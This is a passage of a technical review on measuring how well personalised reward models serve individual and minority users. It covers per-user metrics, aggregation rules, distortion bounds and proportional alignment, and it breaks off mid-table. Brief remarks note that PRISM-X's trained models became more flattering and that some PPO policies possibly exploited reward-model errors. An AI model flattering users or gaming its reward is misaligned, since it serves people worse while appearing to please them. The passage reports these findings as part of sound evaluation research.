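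PRISM-X's paired design would suit this, but it would need many more participants. A 10 per cent minority of its 530 participants is 53 people, or 212 trials. If their opening choices were spread as evenly as those of all participants, the margin of error on the gap between the personalised and pooled models would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points. The gap for all participants was 3.3 points. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take roughly 640 minority participants, more than the whole study had.

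## Measuring how well one user is served

An experimenter needs a number for how well a method serves a user, whether the judge is a real person or a simulated one. Researchers calculate it in several ways, which can give different impressions of the same user. Suppose Dana likes short, blunt answers, while most users like long, friendly ones. She has made 30 comparisons. An experimenter uses 20 of them to adapt a personalised reward model to her and keeps the other 10 for testing.

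### Measures for a single user

Per-user accuracy is the share of a user's held-out comparisons on which the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score:

accuracy(u) = (comparisons with r(chosen) > r(rejected)) / (all held-out comparisons)

An ordinary reward model gets 4 of Dana's 10 comparisons right, and the personalised one gets 8. With so few comparisons, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the personalised model's 80 per cent accuracy runs from about 49 to 94 per cent, so the true gain could be much smaller. Accuracy also tests the models only on answers that already exist.

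Calibration is about whether the model's confidence is justified. Of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80 per cent should be right. A common measure that reflects this is the log loss, where lower is better:

log loss(u) = −average of log P(the user prefers the chosen answer)

A model that always gives 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69. Suppose the personalised model gives a probability of 0.95 to each of its ten predictions about Dana. If eight are right and two are wrong, its log loss is 0.64, only slightly better. If it gave each prediction 0.8, its log loss would be 0.50 and its accuracy would still be 80 per cent. Overconfidence affects policy training, which uses the size of reward gaps as well as their direction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 0.95 implies a gap about twice as large as 0.8 does, which has roughly the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

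A win rate requires a policy. Dana reads two unlabelled answers to each of 20 new prompts, one from the personalised policy and one from a reference model:

win rate(u) = (wins + half of ties) / prompts

Dana prefers the personalised policy's answer 11 times and the reference model's answer 9 times, so the win rate is 55 per cent. Win rate is the most direct of the measures because Dana judges text that the system wrote. But it depends on the choice of reference model and doesn't show how much better the winning answers were.

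The alignment gap compares the reward a user gets with the reward from a model trained for that user alone:

gap(u) = R(u, policy trained for u alone) − R(u, policy under test)

R is the user's average reward. For a constructed user it can be the true reward, and for Dana it could be her average rating. If her average rating is 60 for the ordinary policy, 68 for the personalised one and 74 for one trained only for her, personalisation has closed 8 points of the original 14-point gap, leaving 6.

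A policy trained for one person isn't necessarily the best possible policy for that person. If it learns from only 20 comparisons, a method that pools data may beat it and make the gap negative. A gap of zero can mean that both models are poor. In Dong and colleagues' PersonalLLM results, individual reward models were better than the shared one for user 8 but worse on average for everyone else. People also use rating scales differently, so Dana's 6 points may not equal another user's 6.

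An adaptation curve plots any of these scores against the number of examples the user has supplied. Dana's might look like this:

| Comparisons from Dana | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 50% | 70% | 80% |

She has to make 10 comparisons to reach 70 per cent accuracy, while a user with common tastes may start above that level without making any. Two methods with the same final accuracy can therefore require very different amounts of work from minority users, some of whom may give up before they see any benefit.

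### New prompts, new users and unfamiliar users

The choice of held-out data determines which kind of future performance a score measures. To test performance on new prompts from known users, the experimenter trains on some of each person's data and tests on the rest. Splitting the data at random makes this test too easy when the data come from conversations, because turns from the same conversation share a subject.

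Raj measured the effect on PRISM with PEBS, his method of fitting a separate line to each participant's ratings. When he split the ratings at random into training and test sets, PEBS reduced the typical error by 8.6 per cent compared with one line for everybody. The reduction was 7.6 per cent when he trained on earlier ratings and tested on later ones, and 5.9 per cent when he held out whole conversations for testing. So nearly a third of the original gain may have come from training on other ratings in the same conversation.

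Testing a method on new users requires leaving some people out of training. Raj did this for the reward model underlying PEBS, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 21,474 comparisons from 1,113 PRISM participants. It correctly predicted 64.0 per cent of 5,402 comparisons from 278 other participants. That model isn't personalised, so it needed no data from the new participants. For a personalised method, the experimenter also has to split each new person's comparisons, so that the method can adapt to some and be tested on the rest.

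Randomly sampled new users will usually resemble some users in training, so testing on them doesn't measure how well a model serves people unlike any it was trained on. If 5 per cent of PRISM participants share an unusual taste, about 56 of the 1,113 people in Raj's training set have it too. To make the test harder, an experimenter can remove everybody with a certain preference from training, as Kalra and colleagues did with one of the robot's goals. With real people, the closest equivalent is to hold out a cluster of users who make similar choices. Holding out a country is easier but may not work, since people there may share their tastes with people elsewhere.

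The harder test matters most for methods that describe each user as a mixture of tastes learned from other people. For example, if the learned tastes are for detail and humour and their weights can't be negative, no mixture can describe a user who dislikes both, however many comparisons that user makes.

### What PEBS adds

PEBS adjusts the slope and offset of each person's line. This left accuracy unchanged at 68.3 per cent, but it reduced the log loss on people's choices by 5.7 per cent and improved the predicted ratings. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would have missed both improvements. Accuracy was higher in this test than the 64.0 per cent for new people, probably partly because the reward model had already trained on most of the participants.

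Neither gain mainly reflects what people like. Learning each person's offset, which records only how generously they rate, reduced the error in predicted ratings by 7.5 per cent by itself, out of a total reduction of 8.6 per cent. The gain in log loss was concentrated in a minority of users, and the typical comparison hardly changed. Raj links this gain to users with unusual offsets. Under the usual formula, however, offsets cancel when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, so the slopes must be responsible.

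When PEBS combines a person's own estimate with the population's, the weight on the person's own is

weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true values between people, and V is the uncertainty of this person's estimate, which shrinks as they give more ratings. In Raj's figures for PRISM, τ² is about 116 for offsets and V is about 552 divided by the number of ratings. Someone with 6 ratings therefore gets a weight of 0.56, and someone with 50 gets 0.91. If a person's true ratings are 30 points below average, PEBS will, on average, estimate them as 17 points below after 6 ratings.

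This is likely to help most people but hurt unusual people who have given few ratings. Raj reports that the adjustment helped 71.9 per cent of users and hurt 28.1 per cent, and he recommends a separate check on minority raters where extreme cases matter. With no ratings, PEBS is the same as using one line for everybody. It is worse at around three ratings and better from five onwards. Separate unadjusted lines needed 20 ratings to match the single line.

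### Whether better reward models give better answers

Users receive answers, not predictions of their choices. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether the personalised reward models with the highest accuracy also lead to the best answers. They argue that training a policy for every user would cost too much, so they used reward-guided decoding, which steers one shared language model as it writes. At each step the language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

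log π(token) + λ × r(u, text so far plus token)

where π is the language model's probability, r(u, …) is the user's reward model and λ sets the strength of the steering.

The study covered Reddit TL;DR, PRISM and a new benchmark called Pref-LaMP. On each, the researchers trained the reward models on one set of users and adapted them to another. They then computed accuracy on the new users' comparisons twice, once with the reward model alone and once with the combined score that guides text generation. They call the second figure policy accuracy.

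On TL;DR, the methods ranked quite differently by reward-model accuracy than by policy accuracy. Kendall's τ between the two rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. A method that gives each user their own small network scored 77 per cent as a reward model, but its policy accuracy was only 55 per cent with the largest language model, which scored 65 per cent without any reward model. LoRe, which describes each user as a mixture of shared reward models, was the exception, with 83 per cent reward-model accuracy and 81 per cent policy accuracy.

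On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29. An ordinary reward model was 78 per cent accurate, while the personalised ones ranged from 53 to 74 per cent. These rankings are unreliable, however, because the researchers used only part of the test set to save computation. Several of their policy accuracies are consistent with 139 comparisons, one for each new user, which would give a margin of error of about 8 points. Noise of this size would make any real correlation look weaker.

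Part of the problem is probably how the system uses the reward models. Most of them were trained on complete answers, but reward-guided decoding uses them to score unfinished ones. Rezk and colleagues add that one badly scored token can change the rest of the answer, even if the average token gets a sensible score.

### Titles that people actually wrote

Policy accuracy still concerns existing text, so Pref-LaMP compares what a model writes with what the user wrote. Its users are researchers, its prompts are abstracts, and the chosen answer is the title that the researcher gave the paper. The rejected answer is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. After adapting to a researcher, the system writes its own title, and the benchmark scores it with ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words it shares with the real one. These are some of the results with a seven-billion-parameter language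 model:

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | – | 45.5 |
| Ordinary reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| Ordinary reward model, averaging over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| PReF (each user has weights on shared features) | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
| User's relevant past examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

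Language models guided by reward models with accuracies from 51 to 85 per cent produced almost equally good titles. Of the four reward models, the one with the highest policy accuracy led to clearly worse titles than the language model produced alone. Yet some reward models gave their own system's output a 99 per cent win rate over the unguided model's, which is a good reason not to use a reward model to evaluate text it helped to produce.

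The other three guided systems scored within about half a point of the unguided model. If steering changed the titles so little, the reward model's accuracy could have had little effect on the scores. This is strong evidence against using personalised reward models this way, but weaker evidence that their accuracy never matters.

Pref-LaMP is also a poor test of personal taste. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can often identify the right one by matching it to the abstract, without any information about the author. This would explain why an ordinary reward model did as well as the best personalised one. Putting a researcher's past examples in the prompt improved the titles by about 3 points over the best reward-guided method, though it gave no gain in ROUGE-1 with the smallest language model. Scoring a title by the words it shares with the published one also has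 limits, since the researcher might prefer the new title.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a related comparison in which a reward model picks the best of 64 finished texts, and the chosen text is again scored by its similarity to the user's own writing. The paper notes that all 64 candidates come from prompts containing the user's profile. Most of the personalisation has therefore happened before the reward model chooses.

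### Answers that differ in fit to the user

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to separate fit to the user from general quality. They used 2,830 questions, each asked by a different person, from a dataset that lists what each person wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covered those points and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the answers covered the personal points, giving the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5.

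Chosen answers were slightly better in general quality. They averaged 4.9 to 5.0 for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, while rejected answers averaged 4.3 to 4.7. A reward model can therefore score above chance by picking the answer with higher general quality.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.94 per cent on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It scored between 97.8 and 99.1 per cent when its prompt included the person's list of points. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personalisation, but the main test withheld the users' profiles, so the question was the models' only information about who was asking. The 75.94 per cent therefore mostly measures how often one person's wishes coincide with what people generally want.

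When the researchers did add each user's earlier questions to the prompt, general reward models became less accurate. Another model, trained to turn that history into a list of the user's likely wishes, recovered the lost accuracy and in many cases exceeded the original level. This is better evidence that the history contains useful information and that reward models have trouble extracting it.

The benchmark has only one question from each person, so it can't provide per-user accuracy or an adaptation curve. Which answer counts as preferred depends on the wishes each person listed, not on a choice they made between the answers, so these people resemble constructed users.

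### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Ma and colleagues also checked whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of answers, and they call it a "faithful predictor". They used six ordinary reward models with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In best-of-N sampling, the language model wrote 16 answers and the reward model picked one. Separately, they used PPO to train the language model on the reward. A larger Qwen model then scored the answers on how well they covered each person's points. The accuracies below are averages over the three subject areas.

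| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Of the six reward models, the most accurate gave the best answers, but the least accurate gave the second best, well ahead of the other four. Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. A random ranking of six models would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy was measured on around a thousand comparisons. This makes the individual accuracies precise, but the correlation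 is still calculated from only six models.

Their benchmark predicted the results better than two earlier ones, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14, so it may well be an improvement. But the claim that accuracy reliably identifies the better reward model is too strong. Kendall's τ, calculated from the same rankings, is 0.20 for best-of-16 and 0.33 for PPO. Rezk and colleagues found values from 0.08 to 0.31 and called this a crisis. The two studies' numbers are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about how to describe a weak correlation.

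The two studies' designs differ enough that one study's findings could also hold in its own setting but not in the other's. Best-of-N sampling chooses among finished answers, which is closer to what a reward model learns than scoring half-written ones, so accuracy ought to matter more there. But none of Ma and colleagues' six reward models was personalised, so the study doesn't test whether better personalised reward models give better personalised answers. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, and two of the trained policies scored below the untrained model's 0.136, possibly because they had exploited errors in the reward.

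Other evidence is mixed. *P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) reports that its method improved both the accuracy of a personalised reward model and the answers produced with it. This is encouraging, but a result for one method doesn't show that accuracy would rank a whole set of methods correctly. For preferences that most people share, LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (2024) reports a good correlation between reward models' average accuracy and people's rankings of the policies after DPO training. Li and colleagues found the opposite relationship in their runs on a general dataset, though they measured how well the trained policies themselves ranked answers.

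These results support using reward-model accuracy to show whether a method has learned anything about a user. But to test whether the user gets better answers, the experimenter has to generate answers as the finished system would and ask the user to judge them.

### The limit set by a person's own inconsistency

Dong and colleagues used the consistency of people's choices as the upper limit on accuracy but had no data on how consistent real people are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 10 people to repeat comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons, and in 58.6 per cent of those where the original preference had been slight.

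The rate of agreement isn't itself the highest possible accuracy. Suppose Dana chooses answer A over B with probability p each time, independently of her last choice. The chance that two of her choices agree is

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. A model that always predicts her more likely choice would then be right 80 per cent of the time, more often than she agrees with herself. But she might instead choose consistently on 36 per cent of comparisons and at random on the rest. Her choices would still agree 68 per cent of the time, but the best possible accuracy would also be 68 per cent. So an agreement rate of 68 per cent means the best possible accuracy is between 68 and 80 per cent. If Dana had that agreement rate, her personalised model's 80 per cent accuracy could hardly be improved.

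The study was too small to establish a general ceiling. Its 75 comparisons leave a margin of error of about 11 points, even before allowing for differences between people. Individual ratings can also vary, as when one PRISM participant scored the same answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* presents this as an example of an unsettled opinion, but it comes from a set of cases selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't indicate how common such changes are.

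Experimenters can look for inconsistency without repeating a question. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) suggests checking for cycles, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This needs fewer judgments but misses a lot of inconsistency, because even a person who chose at random would produce a cycle in only a quarter of such triples. A person who answers carefully can also produce a cycle by judging one pair on grammar and another on fluency.

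A dataset can be highly reliable as a whole even when individuals are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in models' answers, repeatedly split its data in half and estimated average preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.97 to 0.98. Random changes of mind largely cancel out in an average over many choices, but they still affect predictions of one person's next choice.

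The ceiling can also differ between users. A method that predicts 80 per cent of choices for a user whose ceiling is 95 per cent has much more left to learn than one that predicts 70 per cent for a user whose ceiling is 72 per cent. An experimenter comparing service to minority and majority users should therefore repeat some questions with both groups to estimate their ceilings.

### Immediate preference and longer-term benefit

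All the measures so far depend on what a person chooses or writes at a particular moment, but people can consistently prefer something that serves them badly later. A student may always choose a finished solution over a hint and then fail the exam. A personalised method that learned this preference would score well on accuracy, win rate and alignment gap, even though the student would practise less as the method improved. PRISM-X gives reason for concern, because training on people's choices made its models more flattering as well as more popular.

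Repeating the comparison wouldn't reveal the problem, because the student would make the same choice again. The experimenter would need to ask later whether the answer had helped, or measure a result such as the exam mark. Such results are slow to collect and often have several causes. Many requests, like those for a poem or a joke, have no later result to measure.

An experimenter who decides what is good for users may also impose the majority's idea of a good outcome on the minority users the experiment is meant to protect. For example, a user might want religious advice after a bereavement, while the experimenter scores answers by how closely they follow secular counselling practice. It is safer to let users name their own goals at the start and judge their progress later, and to report those judgements beside their immediate choices.

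## Turning many users' scores into one result

To compare methods, an experimenter usually reduces many users' scores to a single number, and the way they do this determines which users count most. Suppose 90 users with common tastes make 10 test comparisons each, and a reward model predicts 80 per cent of their choices. Another 10 users with uncommon tastes make 40 comparisons each, and the model predicts 50 per cent of theirs. Depending on how the experimenter summarises these results, the model's accuracy is anywhere from 50 to 77 per cent.

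### What each summary values

Pooled accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of comparisons, here 920 / 1,300 = 0.71. Every comparison counts equally, so people who supply more of them have more influence. The best argument for pooling is that it estimates how often a system will be right, provided the test comparisons resemble the requests the system will receive. In the example, the minority gets 31 per cent of the weight because its members rated so many comparisons. More often a minority supplies little data, so pooling hides how accurate the predictions are for its members.

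Macro accuracy by user averages each user's accuracy and gives 0.77. It weights all users equally, however many ratings they give, which is a natural choice if the aim is to serve people rather than requests. Macro accuracy by group averages the two groups' accuracies and gives 0.65, so each minority user counts nine times as much as each majority user. This weighting is hard to defend for arbitrary groups, since splitting a group in two doubles its weight. It makes more sense when a developer has an obligation to each community, such as providing a working product in every official language of a country.

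The worst-group score is 0.50. Chakraborty and colleagues justify maximising this score with the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which society should raise the utility of whoever has least. Under this rule, gains for well-served users cannot make up for a loss to the worst-off group. The rule is most persuasive when service below some level is useless or harmful, because an average would let a developer offset that failure with small improvements for everyone else.

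A lower-percentile score gives similar priority to badly served people but doesn't need group labels. It can be the score that 10 per cent of users fall below, or the average score of the lowest 10 per cent, which in the example is again 0.50. Its main advantage is that it can reveal badly served people scattered across every recorded group. But the lowest tenth may be different people under each method, so a higher score doesn't show that any particular person gained.

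The majority–minority gap, here 0.30, measures inequality as a problem in itself. It is useful when two groups have an equal claim to good service, because it can reveal growing inequality even when both groups' scores rise. But a developer can close the gap by serving the majority worse, so a report should give both groups' scores alongside it.

Proportional representation requires each group's influence on a policy's answers to match its share of the population. A group making up a tenth of users would determine about a tenth of the answers. This stops a narrow majority from deciding everything, and it doesn't require measuring how much each group benefits. Because proportional representation concerns the policy's answers, accuracy can't measure it.

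### The same results with different weights

Chakraborty and colleagues' accuracy table for a single reward model shows how much the weights matter. As the ratio of majority to minority users in training rose from 1:1 to 10:1, minority accuracy fell from 0.704 to 0.420. The table's "total" column is the equal-weight mean of the two groups, probably because the test set stayed balanced while the training data became skewed. The population-weighted column below is not in their paper but was recalculated from their group accuracies. At 10:1, for example, it is (10 × 0.716 + 0.420) / 11 = 0.689.

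| Majority to minority | Equal-weight mean ("total") | Population-weighted mean (recalculated) | Worst group | Majority minus minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.668 | −0.036 |
| 2:1 | 0.608 | 0.648 | 0.488 | 0.240 |
| 6:1 | 0.588 | 0.685 | 0.452 | 0.272 |
| 10:1 | 0.568 | 0.689 | 0.420 | 0.296 |

An experimenter whose test set matched the population would see a pooled score of 0.689 at 10:1, slightly higher than at 1:1, and might conclude that the skewed data had done no harm. From 2:1 onwards, the pooled score rises while minority accuracy keeps falling, mainly because the minority's share of the population shrinks. Even if the model got all of the minority's comparisons wrong at 10:1, the pooled score would still be 0.651.

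The pooled figure correctly describes how often the model would be right across that population. But two papers could report "overall accuracy" for this same model as 0.568 and 0.689 only because their test sets included different users.

### Equal accuracy across inferred clusters

*P-GenRM* uses macro accuracy, which gives each cluster equal weight, to check that minority groups receive equal consideration. On PRISM, its macro accuracy was 0.6521, almost equal to the 0.6532 it scored when each comparison had equal weight. The clusters contain between 18 and 930 comparisons, with a median of 105, so a model that did well only in the large clusters would have a much lower score by cluster than by comparison.

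Two competing models do show such a drop. An ordinary fine-tuned reward model with 70 billion parameters falls from 63.4 to 60.6 per cent, and a fine-tuned model that also uses SynthesizeMe's written prompts falls from 63.7 to 61.5 per cent. This is some evidence that small clusters are harder to predict and that P-GenRM handles them better.

The meaning of equality across clusters depends on how the clusters are formed. P-GenRM writes a description of the user's preferences for each prompt, converts the descriptions into embeddings, and groups similar ones with the K-means algorithm. One person can therefore be in different clusters when asking about music and about morality. The clusters also depend on the accuracy of these descriptions, so a dissenter wrongly described as a typical user ends up in a typical cluster.

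Dividing the test comparisons into groups at random would also give nearly equal macro and pooled scores, because every group would have the same expected accuracy. In P-GenRM's results, the standard deviation of accuracy between clusters is 0.040. With clusters of these sizes, chance alone would produce roughly 0.05 if the model were equally accurate in all of them. The results therefore give no sign that accuracy differs between clusters, but they can't show that the clusters separate well-served users from badly served ones.

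For example, suppose that in every cluster, 80 per cent of the comparisons come from typical users and 20 per cent from dissenters. If the model predicts typical users' choices with 70 per cent accuracy and dissenters' choices with 45 per cent accuracy, every cluster scores 65 per cent, and the macro and pooled scores are identical. To detect the lower accuracy for dissenters, the experimenter would have to group people by something the model did not infer, such as how often they disagree with other raters of the same answers.

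### The lowest of many scores

The lowest cluster score in P-GenRM's results is 0.5806, which may be partly due to chance. The lowest of many measured scores is usually below the true lowest score, because it tends to come from a group that happened to score below its true level in the test.

If a model's true accuracy is 0.65 for each of ten groups, and each group is tested on 50 comparisons, the standard deviation of each measured accuracy is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 50) ≈ 0.067. The lowest of ten independent normal values is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected minimum is about 0.65 − 1.54 × 0.067 ≈ 0.55. A paper could then report a worst-group accuracy of 55 per cent even though the true accuracy is the same for every group. By the same calculation, the expected gap between the best and worst groups is about 21 percentage points.

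The bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the amount of data from each. These are the expected minimums when the true accuracy is 0.65 everywhere:

| Comparisons per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

A researcher who divides users into many small groups will tend to report a lower worst-group score than one who uses two broad groups, even for the same model. Worst-group scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the number and size of the groups are similar. Lower-percentile scores have the same problem when each user has few comparisons, though averaging over many low-scoring users makes them more stable.

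One remedy is to choose the group before seeing the scores, for example one that models served badly in earlier studies. Another is to use half of the test data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy. In the ten-group example, the second half would give about 0.65 on average, showing no real problem with that group. If 50 clusters of P-GenRM's median size all had the same true accuracy, the expected minimum would be about 0.55, so P-GenRM's observed minimum of 0.58 does not indicate a problem.

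### Distortion

Every summary so far can also serve as a training objective. Optimising even the simplest of them, users' average satisfaction, turns out to be difficult. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a training method can fall short of it:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

A method's distortion is the highest average utility a developer could give users with full knowledge of their preferences, divided by the average utility the method gives them. It is calculated for the population on which the method does worst, assuming unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the average utility they could have had.

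In Gölz and colleagues' model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a reward gap equal to s times the difference in utility. (They write s as β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The higher s is, the more reliably users choose what they prefer. A user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 73 per cent of the time if s is 1, and 99.3 per cent if s is 5.

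When users reliably choose the answer they value more, their choices show little about how strongly they prefer it. Suppose s is 10. Sixty per cent of users value answer A at 0.3 and B at 0, so they choose A 95 per cent of the time. The other 40 per cent value B at 1 and A at 0, so they almost always choose B. A wins 57 per cent of comparisons, although its average utility is only 0.18 and B's is 0.40. A method that always gives A has a distortion of 2.2 on this population. The minority's preference is more than three times as strong as the majority's, but the only sign of this in the comparisons is that the minority chooses its preferred answer almost 100 per cent of the time rather than 95.

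The general bounds are as follows, with approximations for large s:

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per user | At least s/2 | At least s/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | s/2 | s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between s and a multiple of s² | Exponential in s or worse |

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) treats training as a game between two policies and looks for one that no other policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Its distortion matches the lower bound for all methods, (s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ), which is 1.08 when s is 1 and 2.53 when s is 5. For RLHF and DPO with a KL limit, distortion can be unbounded if the two answers in a pair aren't sampled independently. Collecting more comparisons from each user doesn't bring the distortion of RLHF or NLHF below s/2, because neither method uses how one person's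 choices relate to each other.

These bounds describe worst cases, and the loss in a real population may be much smaller. They are good evidence that a high win rate doesn't guarantee high average welfare, but they don't predict the loss for any particular model.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the idea to groups, which may overlap. It compares each group's average utility with the average utility the group would get from the best fixed policy for it. The paper's algorithm, GLHF, can give different answers to different groups, and it achieves NLHF's bound for every group at once. The algorithm's error for a group depends on the expected number of comparisons from that group. For a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, the dataset must therefore be 20 times as large as for the whole population to reach the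 same precision.

A test of GLHF used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings to measure utility. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for NLHF. This means the worst-served group got about 93 per cent of the utility its own best policy would provide, compared with 78 per cent under NLHF. However, NLHF had to use one policy for everybody, while GLHF was given each person's groups, so much of the gain may come from that information rather than from a better way of combining preferences.

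The guarantee also depends on how well the groups reflect people's preferences. If group membership is unrelated to what people like, the bound is no better than for a single policy, but a group whose members share a favourite answer can get close to its best possible result. The guarantee applies to a group's average, so it doesn't protect a member whose tastes differ from the rest of the group's.

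### Average reward or the worst-off group

Shirali and colleagues argue that when a developer must give everyone the same policy, it should maximise the average reward across types of user. They reason that because comparisons don't fix the zero point of a group's rewards, an acceptable rule for combining rewards should rank answers the same way wherever those zero points lie. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) does so. This excludes both the max-min rule and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together. Among weighted sums, they favour the plain average because any other choice counts some people more than others.

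Supporters of max-min can reply that a group's reward can be measured by its shortfall from the best policy for that group, as in the alignment gap, instead of from an arbitrary zero. The rule would then minimise the largest shortfall. Adding a constant to a group's rewards changes both rewards equally, so the shortfall stays the same. The proof doesn't exclude this approach, because it covers only rules that value an answer by the rewards for that answer. Shirali and colleagues note that Borda count falls outside the proof for the same reason. The drawback is that a group's shortfall also depends on which other answers are possible. If someone writes a new answer that only one group would love, that group's shortfall grows even though the answers it receives haven't changed.

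Averaging gives more influence to users with larger gaps between their scores. A constant added to all of one user's scores cancels out when answers are compared, but the size of the gaps still affects the result. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, larger gaps mean more consistent choices, so a decisive person counts for more than a hesitant one, even if both would benefit equally from a good answer. Max-min on shortfalls has the same problem, so both rules compare people's welfare.

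The average is also hard to estimate. In the 60–40 example, the majority's rewards favour A by 3 points and the minority's favour B by 10. The average gap is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2, which favours B, but a pooled reward model is fitted to choices, 57 per cent of which go to A, so it gives A a lead of about 0.3. To measure the minority's gap from choices alone, an experimenter would have to wait for its members to pick A, which they do about once in 22,000 comparisons.

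Better information about raters helps only up to a point. Two choices linked to the same person allow an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of user judges every pair, Shirali and colleagues can construct a DPO-style loss that finds the right policy with enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no such loss can use the other pairs and still guarantee the right policy. If ten types chose independently at random, they would all agree on about one pair in 500. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

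*The Sign Estimator* offers a simpler approach, which fits which answer people prefer rather than exactly how strongly they prefer it. This approach recovers the direction of the population's average preference "under natural conditions", and it predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method on real and simulated data. When comparisons are anonymous, those conditions must exclude populations like the 60–40 one, because a 57 per cent majority for A could equally come from people who all mildly prefer A. Those conditions are most likely to fail when a minority has unusually strong preferences.

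### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose giving each answer a probability related to the share of people who like it best. They state four axioms, or requirements, for a fair rule:

- Monotonicity: if an answer rises in people's rankings, its probability must not fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everybody prefers one answer to another, the policy must favour it.
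- Population-proportional alignment: each answer's probability must be at least α times the share of people who rank it first, for some α above zero.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a limit that depends on a group's size applies to how much probability the group can win for its favourite by misreporting its preferences.

RLHF and NLHF both fail the last two axioms. Without a KL penalty, both turn a 51–49 split in favour of A into a policy that always gives A, and a 2-point change in opinion would switch every answer to B. Picking a person at random and giving their favourite answer would satisfy all four axioms with α = 1, but how many people rank each answer first can't be determined from pairwise comparisons.

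Pairwise comparisons set an upper limit on how many people can rank an answer first. If an answer wins only 40 per cent of comparisons against some rival, at most 40 per cent of people can rank it first. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit for each answer from its worst head-to-head result and make the answer's probability proportional to it. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, 30 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 10 per cent rank them C, B, A. The limits are 60, 40 and 10 per cent, which add up to 110, so the policy gives A 55 per cent of the time, B 36 per cent and C 9 per cent. A and C each get 91 per cent of their fair share, so α is 0.91.

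Proportionality reduces a policy's popularity. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF won 78 per cent of comparisons against a random choice of film, but its α was zero because it completely ignored some people's favourites. The proportional policy won 60 per cent, with an α of 0.49. An adjustable version can be set between the two. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both satisfy proportional alignment and always choose an answer that beats every other in majority votes, so some loss of popularity is unavoidable.

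When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, the proportional policy had a lower win rate than DPO, by an amount that depended on the task. On questions about favourite colours, with simulated raters, the proportional policy had a win rate of 62 per cent against the original model, compared with 86 per cent for DPO. Its α was only 0.09, and DPO's was practically zero. On style preferences in answers to general instructions, the proportional policy had a win rate of 84.0 per cent and an α of 0.50, compared with 84.8 per cent and 0.38 for DPO. In the style test, GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons and classified the trained models' answers. Kim and colleagues say that this classification adds noise and obscures the trade-off.

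### The three criteria on one population

The population that ranks A, B and C also shows how the average, max-min and proportional criteria differ. Suppose each person gets a utility of 1 from their favourite and 0 from their last choice. The table gives the results when a second choice is worth 0.5 and when it is worth 0.1.

| Policy | Average (0.5) | Worst group (0.5) | Average (0.1) | Worst group (0.1) |
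|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
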